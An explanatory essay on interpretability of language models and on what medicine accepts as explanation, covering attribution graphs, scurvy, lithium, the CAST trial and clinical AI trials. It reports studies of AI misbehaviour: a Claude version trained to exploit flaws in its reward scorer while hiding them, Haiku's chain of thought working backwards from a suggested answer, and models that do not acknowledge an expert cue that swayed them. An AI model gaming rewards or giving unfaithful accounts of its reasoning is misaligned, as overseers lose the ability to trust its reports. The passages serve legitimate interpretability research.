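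Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. The prompt doesn't mention preeclampsia, but the attribution graph contains features for it. Features for the patient's condition and symptoms feed into these, and pregnancy contributes most, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then feed into features for its other symptoms, including the two likely answers. The graph also contains weaker evidence of an alternative diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

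To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for other symptoms of preeclampsia switched off, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disorders. This new answer fitted the other diagnosis in the graph, so the suppression did more than disrupt the model.

This resembles MYCIN's reply to WHY, which gave the goal that a question served. The graph shows that the question about vision serves a suspected diagnosis of preeclampsia. It doesn't explain how preeclampsia affects eyesight, and it can't establish that this patient has the condition. But a doctor who learned that the blood pressure reading was wrong would have good reason to distrust the suggested question.

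The researchers had chosen a textbook case, and a less typical one was harder to interpret. A 45-year-old man had been tired and short of breath for a month, and his ankles were slightly swollen. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. The graph contained features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. Asking about chest pain is a good way to tell them apart, but the researchers couldn't determine from the graph whether that was why the model had chosen the question or whether the more urgent diagnosis had influenced the answer.

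### What the model answers when asked how it did the sum

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had used the school method, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1. They also traced the 95 in this conversation and found the same kinds of features as before. The reply explains well why 36 + 59 equals 95, but it misdescribes how Haiku calculated the sum.

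Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts, and it learned to calculate them through adjustments to its weights, so its explanations need not match its calculations. In the preeclampsia case, however, the model went on to write that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia, which agrees with the graph.

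The reasoning that models write out before they answer, called a *chain of thought*, can be unfaithful too. The researchers gave Haiku a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and suggested that the final answer was 4. Haiku can't work out this cosine directly. The graph showed that it worked backwards from the suggestion, dividing 4 by 5 and writing the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written reasoning ended at those instead. In a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever they suggested.

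More recent models have similar problems with explanations written after an answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Four models then had to explain their answers. In three of them, at most 1.8% of each model's explanations attributed the answer to the expert. In the fourth, 6.4% did.

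*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more favourable results. It tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and measured how much a model's explanations help someone predict its behaviour. The explanations often helped, and they helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack.

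These results are compatible because an explanation can help predict most of a model's answers and still omit the cue that changed one of them. Haiku's description of the school method would let a reader predict every sum that Haiku gets right, but it is wrong about how Haiku calculates them. Predictive success is more useful to someone who wants to know what a model will do than to someone who suspects a hidden influence on a particular answer.

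Some researchers have studied whether training can make models' self-descriptions more faithful. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make decisions and then asked them, in a separate conversation, about the preferences behind those decisions. In one model, faithfulness rose to 0.83 without training in self-description. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to explain themselves. The models' behaviour drifted during training, and their explanations matched the new behaviour more closely than they matched the fixed examples the models were learning from.

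Faithfulness is difficult to measure. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model to explain its prediction can change the prediction. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), tests of faithfulness rely on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. A model's explanation of its own prediction is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to check by changing the prompt or looking inside the model.

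### How much the graphs leave out

The Anthropic researchers report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Someone with practice can often spot a key mechanism within ten minutes, but usually needs an hour or two to work out the overall picture, and testing it can take longer.

The replacement network is a rough copy of the original model. For Haiku, the normalised error in reproducing the MLP layers was 21.7%, where 0 would be perfect. The researchers also tested a replacement without error nodes for a smaller, 18-layer model. Its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. To leave out the easiest cases, they included only those where the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

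Error nodes make the copy exact on a given prompt by adding numbers that nobody can interpret. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% began in error nodes. In another case, a user asked for malicious software in deliberately garbled spelling, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes for the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

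The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar problem with another kind of circuit diagram. The circuits that researchers interpreted scored only 0.21 for faithfulness, and removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

Making a graph readable removes more of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues drew the graph for one acronym at several levels of detail and scored how much of the important nodes' input each version accounted for. The score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 (their usual level of detail), and 0.58 with 27. The simple diagrams in their papers leave out still more, including "boring" but necessary features, such as those indicating that a prompt is about mathematics.

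Holding attention fixed leaves a different kind of gap in the explanation. Suppose a story mentions Aunt Sally and later has the word "Aunt" again. The graph shows that Haiku predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not why the model retrieved that name, which is presumably that it came after "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right.

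The replacement model may also reach the right output through a different computation than the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Their graphs were better at predicting which features influence each other, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's predicted influence and the measured effect of removing it.

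### What later work has improved

Most progress has been on attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to attribution graphs. The method breaks the strength of the link between two positions into a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. For Aunt Sally, an important pair would be "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". If 235 features are active at each position, a single link has 235 × 235 = 55,225 possible pairs, so these explanations also need heavy pruning.

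A 2026 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread applied this to rhyme by examining why a model that is writing "gleam" attends to the line break after "dream", and found features for an "ea" sound at the end of a line. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the space in which a model compares positions and splits it into a few interpretable components. A team at Fudan University has built replacements that cover attention as well as the MLP layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone draw the resulting graphs for a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B.

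According to Neuronpedia, other groups reproduced many of the original findings and got generally sensible graphs, though some parts were missing or uninterpretable. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to a model that takes images as well as text, but human experts still had to work out the final circuit.

Whether the replacement follows the same steps as the original has become a more pressing question. Each of Anthropic's features can contribute to many later layers, which shortens the paths in a graph. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this design on a toy model whose true computation was known. If the model computes B from A and then C from B, the replacement can learn to compute C directly from A, because this needs fewer active features and so reduces the penalty in training. Its output is still correct,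 but the explanation omits step B. The paper found preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

Ameisen and colleagues had seen a possible case of this. In a graph about capital cities, an older design showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The new design merged the Copenhagen features into the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But if the features do reinforce each other across layers in the original model, the new graph is less faithful to it.

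### What evidence such claims need

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should match each claim about a model's internals to the kind of causal evidence behind it, distinguishing between associations, interventions and counterfactuals. In the preeclampsia example, the features are active in texts about preeclampsia, which is an association. Suppressing them changed the model's answer, which is the result of an intervention.

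Neither result shows that these features are the only mechanism by which Haiku recognises preeclampsia. Other features might do the same job, and different ones might matter for another patient. Joshi and colleagues stress that changing an output by altering a component doesn't prove that the model needs that component, or that no other component would have the same effect. To say what would have happened in a particular case, researchers also have to specify what they are holding fixed. The addition experiments held the attention patterns fixed, so they don't show what would have happened if those had changed too.

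There is also more than one way to divide a network's activity into features. In the two-neuron network, "C" and "A and B" fit the numbers equally well. A small reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that the features are the concepts the model uses.

In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims with the evidence for them. About half could be read as overstating the evidence. The researchers attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable. For example, "encodes" may mean only that a program can recover some information from a layer, but many readers will assume that the model uses that information.

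Eftekharizadeh shows how a favourable result can mislead even when it comes from an intervention. The study tested whether a model draws on the expert's supposed choice when explaining its answer, even if it doesn't mention that choice. In one model, a pattern of internal activity almost perfectly predicted which option the expert had named (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Altering this pattern while the model explained its answer changed which words were likely to come next. Random alterations with similar geometry had less effect, so the pattern seemed to matter.

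The final check was to derive a pattern in the same way from scrambled labels, so it contained no information about which option the expert had named. Altering this meaningless pattern produced 61 to 76% of the effect of altering the original one. Eftekharizadeh's verdict was "not established", so the model may still use the information in some other way. A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the result is hard to interpret because the alterations being compared differed in size.

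A similar check would strengthen the preeclampsia result. Researchers could repeatedly suppress unrelated but equally active features by the same amount and count how often the answer changes to decreased appetite. DeGrave and colleagues used random patches in a similar way to test the markers on X-rays.

### Is it worth looking inside?

Joanna Bryson, who writes about AI ethics and regulation, argues in *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)* that explanations at the level of individual weights are useless. She compares an AI system to a bank, where an auditor asks for the accounts rather than a map of the employees' synapses. Likewise, people set a table without worrying about whether its molecules will hold together.

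Bryson wants companies to keep records of how they built and tested a system, because the law can hold only people responsible. People affected by the system should also be able to have someone vary its inputs to see what changes the output, or to see logs of its decisions. With these records and tests, people could answer many questions about the pregnant patient's case. A hospital could enter a normal blood pressure and see whether the output still included a question about her vision. If the advice harmed her, a court would want to know who approved the model for hospital use and on what evidence.

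The objection is convincing against printing every multiplication, but attribution graphs instead replace the network with a more readable model. This is closer to another kind of explanation on Bryson's list, fitting a transparent model to an opaque one. Bryson thinks people do this to themselves, because we often don't know why we do something and guess using what others have taught us about human behaviour. She thinks such models could be useful but would let companies decide whether to provide them, as long as the companies are liable for what their systems do.

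Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, don't mention Bryson, but they give a reason for wanting more. They argue that safety requires understanding how a system's parts work together, because nobody can test every possible input. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. Researchers who looked inside the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and suggests where similar ones will occur.

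Kästner and Crook recommend studying complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by breaking a behaviour down into simpler functions, finding the parts that perform them, and testing the result by experiment. They describe a team that did this for InceptionV1, an image network, and found a group of neurons that detects curves using about 50,000 parameters across five layers. Early neurons respond to simple patterns of light and dark, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves. The researchers then set the weights of a similar curve detector by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is a demanding test of an explanation, because a missing or mistaken step would probably have made the copy behave differently.

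Kästner and Crook also answer several objections. Researchers don't need to study all 175 billion parameters of a model like GPT-3, because the same patterns recur and a fairly abstract description is often enough. Neuroscientists still don't understand the brain, but researchers studying a network can read every connection and repeat an experiment exactly, which neuroscientists can't do. The work is slow and expensive, so Kästner and Crook accept that it may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high. They add that requiring such slow work could give politicians and the public time to decide whether to allow a system at all.

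Karimi (2026), in *Position*, describes tracing a network's internals as a successful form of exact causal discovery, but says that people can't follow billions of low-level steps without grouping them into larger, meaningful ones. Bryson and the Anthropic researchers could both agree that people need this grouping, but they might still disagree about whether anyone other than the developer should require it.

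Looking inside a model is most useful when its answers conceal something. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers during training. Those researchers had also penalised the model for mentioning the flaws, so asking it about its motives would not have revealed their influence. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic, but in only one of the same texts when they weren't formatted as conversations. One of the model's odd habits was to end a poem it had written with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing this feature and related ones reduced the probability of that from about 48% to 12%.

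But the researchers knew what had been hidden, so the result doesn't show they would have found it without that knowledge. They warn that their method would very likely miss important computations of this kind, and that finding nothing suspicious would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. For now, an attribution graph can help prove that a model has a particular fault, but a regulator deciding whether the model is safe to use still needs Bryson's records and tests.

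## Scurvy, lithium and heart-rhythm drugs: what medicine accepts as an explanation

Doctors, too, often have to judge a treatment by records and tests because nobody knows how it works. At other times they have had a convincing explanation of how a treatment works but been wrong about the treatment. People who argue about unexplained medical AI have cited both kinds of case, including lemons for scurvy, lithium and a group of heart-rhythm drugs.

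### Lemons that worked and limes that did not

Scurvy rots the gums, weakens the limbs and eventually kills. On one of the ships that Lord Anson took round the world in the early 1740s, it killed at least 380 of 510 men, according to Ulrich Tröhler's commentary in the James Lind Library. In May 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six remedies on HMS *Salisbury*. Chick, in *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin*, quotes his description. He took twelve sailors whose cases were "as similar as I could have them", kept them in one place on the same diet, and gave each pair one of the following:

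- cider
- elixir of vitriol, which contains sulphuric acid
- vinegar
- seawater
- two oranges and a lemon a day
- a paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients

The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the men who had eaten it was fit for duty, and the other was soon well enough to nurse the rest. Lind decided who got which treatment, and he gave the seawater to two of the sickest men, so the trial was not randomised, although Boge and Mosig say it was.

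Lind gave no reason for choosing these six remedies. Hughes, in *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy*, points out that the trial succeeded because one of them happened to contain vitamin C. A popular list of remedies by the preacher John Wesley included several fruit and herb juices. If Lind had picked certain remedies from that list, all twelve men would almost certainly have recovered and he would have learned little.

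Since Lind didn't know what in the fruit cured scurvy, he couldn't tell which ways of preserving it would work. He recommended a syrup, made by heating the juice for several hours in a basin set in nearly boiling water. Hughes followed the recipe and measured the vitamin C. The juice of 25 oranges contained about 384 milligrams, the fresh syrup 192, and the syrup after four weeks in storage only 50. A sailor needs perhaps 5 to 10 milligrams a day to avoid scurvy, so the fresh syrup held enough for one man for 19 to 38 days, but the stored syrup only enough for 5 to 10. Two surgeons could easily reach opposite conclusions about the syrup if one used it fresh and the other used it after weeks in storage.

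The British navy did not issue lemon juice generally until 1795, 42 years after Lind published his results. Tröhler thinks the delay was not unreasonable at first, because the responsible board received a great many suggestions about scurvy and much of what Lind recommended did not work. Once sailors got the juice, the effect was obvious. Chick reports that the naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 patients with scurvy in 1780 and two between 1806 and 1810.

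This success did not show why lemons worked. In 1800 the naval physician Trotter, in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid*, vouched that crystals of citric acid worked as well as the freshest fruit, although pure citric acid contains no vitamin C. Lind's own trial was evidence against acidity, since the men given vinegar or vitriol had not improved as the men given fruit had. According to the BBC's *James Lind*, however, the belief that acidity cured scurvy led the Admiralty to try cheaper Caribbean limes in the 1860s. People called both lemon and lime juice "lime juice", which helped to hide the change.

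In 1875 an Arctic expedition set out with plenty of lime juice and suffered badly from scurvy within its first winter. An earlier expedition, which had carried lemon juice, had stayed almost free of the disease for two years. An official inquiry could not explain the difference. Doctors lost faith in the juice and looked for other causes, including poisoning by tainted meat. A voyage to Franz Josef Land in the 1890s provided some evidence for this theory. Men who ate fresh bear meat and no lime juice stayed well, while men on the ship who ate canned and salted meat got scurvy despite a daily ration of juice. Captain Scott's Antarctic expeditions chose their provisions based on the tainted-meat theory, and Chick has little doubt that Scott and his companions had scurvy when they died.

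Other explanations were easier to invent and harder to test. *Addenda to the Report of a Case of Scurvy* describes two men who received lime juice on a polar voyage, only one of whom recovered quickly. The report suggests that the other man may have been too worried about his wife and children to recover as quickly.

Boge and Mosig argue that such unexplained failures kept the remedy in dispute until chemists identified vitamin C around 1930. The vitamin explains nearly all of these failures, because heat and contact with copper destroy it and limes contain less of it than lemons. It also explains why guinea pigs get scurvy and rats, which make their own vitamin C, do not.

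But experimenters had answered the most urgent questions before anyone identified the molecule. In 1907 Holst and Frölich showed that guinea pigs fed only on grain developed a disease like scurvy, then tested which foods cured it and how much drying and long cooking weakened those foods. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) reported that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice and that preserved lime juice was useless. A monkey that had developed severe scurvy on a small ration of lime juice recovered on the same amount of lemon juice. The researchers knew only that some foods contained a substance that preparation could destroy, but by measuring its effect in animals they could predict when the remedy would fail.

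The same paper notes that symptoms can take four to eight months to appear on a bad diet, so useless lime juice would have seemed to work on a shorter voyage.

### A drug without an agreed mechanism

For about seventy years, doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder, which causes periods of mania and depression. Randomised trials support its use, and *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens*, a recent review, ranks it as the most effective mood stabiliser so far for preventing relapse and reducing the risk of suicide. Researchers have not yet settled how lithium works.

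That review emphasises GSK-3β, an enzyme that lithium inhibits and that helps regulate how easily nerve cells fire. *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder* instead attributes the benefit to several actions inside the cell, with no single target. *Lithium Therapeutic Functions* lists more candidate pathways and concludes that the mechanism "still needs to be fully elucidated".

*At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* is more critical of these theories. Its author's laboratory had found that lithium blocks a rise in cyclic AMP, a messenger inside cells, in patients as well as animals. If this were the main way lithium works, drugs aimed more precisely at cyclic AMP should help patients too, but nobody has produced a useful one. This suggests that lithium works mainly in some other way, but doesn't prove it, because such a drug might fail for other reasons, such as not reaching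 the brain. Another theory, that lithium makes overactive nerve cells run short of a substance called inositol, dominated research for two decades, and recent reviews still list it as a possibility.

Patients can manage without this knowledge because doctors know a good deal about lithium's effects. The dose has to stay within a narrow range, and doctors can check it with a blood test. *Brain Lithium Concentrations Mirror Serum Concentrations in Bipolar Disorder* (Gotkine and Sohrabi, 2026) supports relying on this test, reporting that lithium levels in the brain closely match those in the blood during stable treatment. A meta-analysis described in Psychiatric News' *Bipolar Patients Treated With Lithium Perform Better on Cognitive Tests* (2026) found that lithium improves some kinds of learning and memory but slows mental processing, and a patient can weigh these effects without knowing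 what causes them.

Chemists who want a better drug than lithium have a harder time, because nobody knows which of lithium's actions a new drug should copy. Boge and Mosig point out that it is unclear whether each proposed mechanism produces the benefit or only side effects.

### Heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have them are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. This suggested that they would save lives, and in June 1987 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began to test whether they did.

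The investigators enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first tried the drugs on each patient and monitored the heartbeat. By the end of March 1989, the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%), and only these patients entered the randomised part. Of these, 1,455 received encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The other 272 received a third drug, moricizine, or a placebo.

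The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial after an average of ten months because too many patients on the drugs had died. The table combines figures from the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) with the final count in NEJM Journal Watch (1991).

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, first report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, first report | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
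| Deaths, final count | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

In the first report, patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), which meant nearly five extra deaths for every 100 people treated. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registration, records that the investigators kept comparing moricizine with placebo until August 1991, when they stopped that part of the trial because of excess deaths too.

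The trial admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, so in the short run the drugs had done what the mechanism predicted. The mistake was to assume that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. Damaged heart muscle may cause both the beats and the deaths, in which case suppressing the beats would not remove the danger. This would explain why the drugs did not help, but not why they killed people. CAST established that the drugs caused deaths, but the investigators could not say how.

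*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that earlier drug company records, covering more than 3,000 patients, had shown no sign of such a danger. Such records are hard to interpret partly because heart attack survivors sometimes die anyway, as 3% of those on placebo did. A doctor whose patient died on flecainide therefore had good reason to blame the heart attack.

### London's case for testing first

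The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should require tested accuracy from an AI system before it requires an explanation. In their review of 34 papers, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), Blackman and Veerapen treat him as the figurehead of one side of the debate.

London's argument starts from the state of medical knowledge. Engineers can explain why an arch will carry a load because they understand the relevant causes almost completely. Doctors rarely understand a disease that well, and they prescribe drugs such as lithium on evidence that the drugs work. He holds that when theories are this uncertain, careful testing is often a better guide than theory. For a long time, surgeons removed as much breast tissue as possible from women with cancer because they believed this would make the cancer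 less likely to return, but trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

If models that people can follow are less accurate, preferring them therefore means missing more disease or raising more false alarms. London wants regulators to approve each AI system for particular tasks on which it has been tested, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

Blackman and Veerapen support this with a mathematical argument. The explainable models for a task are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall. This is true, but the two may be equally accurate, and a hospital has to choose among models that someone has built. On the pneumonia records, the additive model that doctors could read scored slightly higher than random forests, which they couldn't read.

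The pneumonia case is also a good test of London's proposal. He attributes the asthma problem to using a model for an untested purpose. He is right, but the researchers discovered the problem because they could read the rule about asthma. Testing the model on more hospital records would only have confirmed its accuracy. A trial of sending patients home would have exposed the danger, but some patients might have died.

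An accurate system may also fail to help patients if doctors ignore or misuse it. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge that preferring interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice" by pointing out that clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes. But a trial can measure whether doctors will use a system, so this reply supports testing systems with the doctors who would use them more than it supports any particular kind of explanation.

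### Boge and Mosig's reply

Boge and Mosig agree with London that trials should establish that an AI system benefits patients before anyone asks how, since it makes no sense to look for the mechanism of a treatment that doesn't work. But they hold that this causal evidence, though necessary, is often not enough for trust. Once hospitals start using a system, it will sometimes fail, and if nobody can say why, doctors may lose confidence in it as they did in citrus juice. They would prepare for such failures with explanations that a laboratory can test on a patient's tissue.

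CAST supports London's argument. The doctors had a plausible causal account and had confirmed part of it in each patient, but only the comparison with placebo showed that the drugs were causing deaths. An explanation of an AI system could likewise pass some laboratory tests and still mislead doctors if nobody checked what happened to the patients.

Lithium is also awkward for Boge and Mosig, since doctors have relied on it for decades without knowing how it works. Boge and Mosig can reply that they never claimed every treatment needs a known mechanism, and that a drug may need less explanation if doctors can monitor its level.

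London has an answer to the scurvy case, which looks like their best. Lind had tested fresh oranges and lemons, and the navy's long experience was with lemon juice. A rule that allowed only tested remedies would have kept the Admiralty from switching to limes based on a theory about acid.

People can apply such a rule only if they can tell when they have changed the remedy. Every cask of juice differed from the last in some way, such as its age, the orchard it came from or its container. No navy could run a new trial for each difference, so someone had to judge which differences mattered, and those who relied on the acid theory judged wrongly. The guinea-pig experiments were a better guide because they measured the juice's power to prevent scurvy, rather than a property people assumed to be responsible. Applying London's rule therefore requires some causal knowledge, though it can be much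 less than a full mechanism.

### Are people stricter with machines than with doctors?

London also thinks critics overestimate how well doctors explain themselves. When a doctor adjusts treatment for an older patient with several illnesses, she draws on associations that she formed over years of practice and that nobody can inspect. She can give reasons for her decision, but other reasons may also fit it, and the ones she gives may not be the ones that led to it. The specialists behind MYCIN's rules often could not justify them either. If doctors' explanations are accepted on these terms, rejecting an AI system because its explanations are reconstructions would be a double standard.

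Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors regularly diagnose diseases without knowing the cause, calling them "idiopathic", and make some diagnoses only by ruling out everything else. The review cites estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms, and that about half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone. But Blackman and Veerapen reject the popular comparison of machine learning models to MRI scanners, because the radiologist who writes an MRI report knows how the machine works, even if the doctor who receives the report may not.

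Blackman and Veerapen quote a reply that a doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it acts on the brain but does know what she took into account. She might say that she would have chosen another drug if the trials had included hardly anyone of her patient's age or ethnicity. With an unexplained model, she can't say which facts about the patient counted. Blackman and Veerapen respond that she can compare the patient with the people in the model's training data in the same way. This works for age and ethnicity, because developers can list them in a table. The comparison would not have revealed the laterality markers that influenced the COVID-19 detectors, because nobody had thought to list those.

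A doctor's reasons can be useful even if she thought of them after making a decision, because a colleague can dispute them and she may change her mind. Blackman and Veerapen want to keep this safeguard by using AI only as one source of advice, with a doctor making the decision. To argue against the claim that explanations help doctors catch errors, they cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. But the same evidence weakens their safeguard, because doctors can't reliably overrule bad predictions they don't recognise.

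The double-standard charge is fair against anyone who assumes doctors always know their own reasons, but it does not show that unexplained models are safe. It could equally be an argument for testing doctors' judgements more often.

### Trials of AI systems

Such testing has become common for AI. Boge and Mosig cite a review of 86 randomised trials, 81% of which had positive results. Most of the trials were small, with a median of 359 patients, and few covered several centres. In one of the larger trials, with more than 15,000 patients, Lin and colleagues tested a model that reads electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Significantly fewer patients died within 90 days in the group whose doctors received alerts from the model.

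The largest test of AI in breast screening, the MASAI trial, took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to Lund University, a model gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The model also marked suspicious spots on the image. Radiologists could see from these marks where to look, but not what the model had detected there or why the score was high.

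*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in January, reports the final results of the trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the model or to the usual double reading. They counted *interval cancers*, the cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the model (roughly 82 cancers) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (roughly 93).

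The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The investigators had decided in advance that the model would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than with double reading, and it passed narrowly. The trial did not show that the model reduced interval cancers, since an increase of up to 18% also fits the data. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) overstates the evidence in its headline. Women in the AI group did have fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only as a description.

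Other results were clearer. Screening with the model found 80.5% of the cancers, while double reading found 73.8%, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. ICT&health adds that earlier analyses had found that using the model cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. This evidence gives a health service short of radiologists good reason to use the model, even if nobody can explain its scores.

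CAST is a reason for some caution about what the trial measured. Finding more cancers is useful only if women live longer or need milder treatment as a result, and some of the cancers that screening finds would never have caused harm. Counting interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed, is a better measure of benefit than counting detected cancers, but it is less direct than counting deaths, as Lin and colleagues did.

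### When the hospital or the patients change

The MASAI results apply to one model working with Swedish radiologists in a programme that would otherwise have used two readers. They do not show how much the model would add where one radiologist reads each mammogram, or how it would perform on images from a scanner it has not encountered.

Drug trials have this problem too. The first CAST report said that nobody knew whether its results applied to other kinds of patient. But one of the papers that Blackman and Veerapen quote argues that the problem is worse for AI, because a model that works in one hospital can fail in another in the same city. Its example is a model for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes, which outperformed expert eye doctors during development but could not grade many of the images taken in a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Unlike the drug in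 a tablet, a model's input varies between hospitals, depending on the camera, the room and the person taking the picture.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that explanations of individual outputs are the wrong remedy, because a model can give a sensible explanation and still be wrong in a new setting. They would rather have developers disclose how they trained and tested the model. This seems right for the Thai hospital, where staff could discover the problem by counting rejected images. Other changes are harder to notice. If a mammography model relies on tiny specks of calcium, a scanner that blurs them could make it miss cancers while every image still looked acceptable. Someone who knew the model relied on the specks would know to check for blurring before the hospital bought the scanner.

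A hospital can also keep measuring the model's performance after a trial, as London recommends. But interval cancers can take two years to appear, so a hospital that tracked only these cancers could screen thousands of women before it noticed a fault, much as a ship could sail for months on useless lime juice. It could notice the fault sooner if a second radiologist read a random sample of the mammograms that the model had assigned to only one.

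## A new class of antibiotics: from a model's prediction to a cause in the bacterium

Laboratories often look for antibiotics by testing thousands of compounds to see which ones stop bacteria from growing. They then try to find out why those compounds work, which can take years. Machine learning models now help to choose the compounds, and a few have also given researchers leads on the cause.

In December 2023, Felix Wong and colleagues reported one such search in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*. A structural class is a family of compounds built around the same chemical core. The class they found works against MRSA, a form of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists methicillin and related drugs.

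### From 39,312 compounds to two

The researchers first added 39,312 compounds, one at a time, to *S. aureus*. Only 512 of them (1.3%) stopped most of the bacterium's growth. The researchers also tested whether the compounds harmed human liver, muscle and lung cells, because many substances that kill bacteria also kill human cells.

They used these results to train graph neural networks, which treat a molecule's atoms as points and its chemical bonds as lines between them. Each atom starts with a list of numbers describing properties such as its element. The network updates each list several times using the lists of the neighbouring atoms, so that it also describes the atom's surroundings, and then combines all the lists into a score. Some networks predicted whether a compound would stop the bacteria, and others whether it would harm human cells.

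The networks scored 12,076,365 compounds, about 300 times as many as the laboratory had already tested. The researchers looked for compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity that did not resemble known antibiotics. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. According to the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, two compounds from the same class looked especially promising.

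### The part of a molecule that drives the prediction

A chemist can use a high score to decide which compound to buy, but not to work out what to look for in the next one. Wong and colleagues therefore searched each high-scoring compound for a *rationale*, the smallest part of the molecule that still has a high predicted activity by itself.

Take an invented molecule made of five parts in a row, A to E, and suppose we call a score high if it is at least 0.6. The search removes parts from the ends and asks the model to score what is left:

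| Fragment | Predicted activity |
|---|---|
| A–B–C–D–E | 0.80 |
| A–B–C–D | 0.35 |
| B–C–D–E | 0.78 |
| C–D–E | 0.74 |
| C–D | 0.31 |
| D–E | 0.22 |

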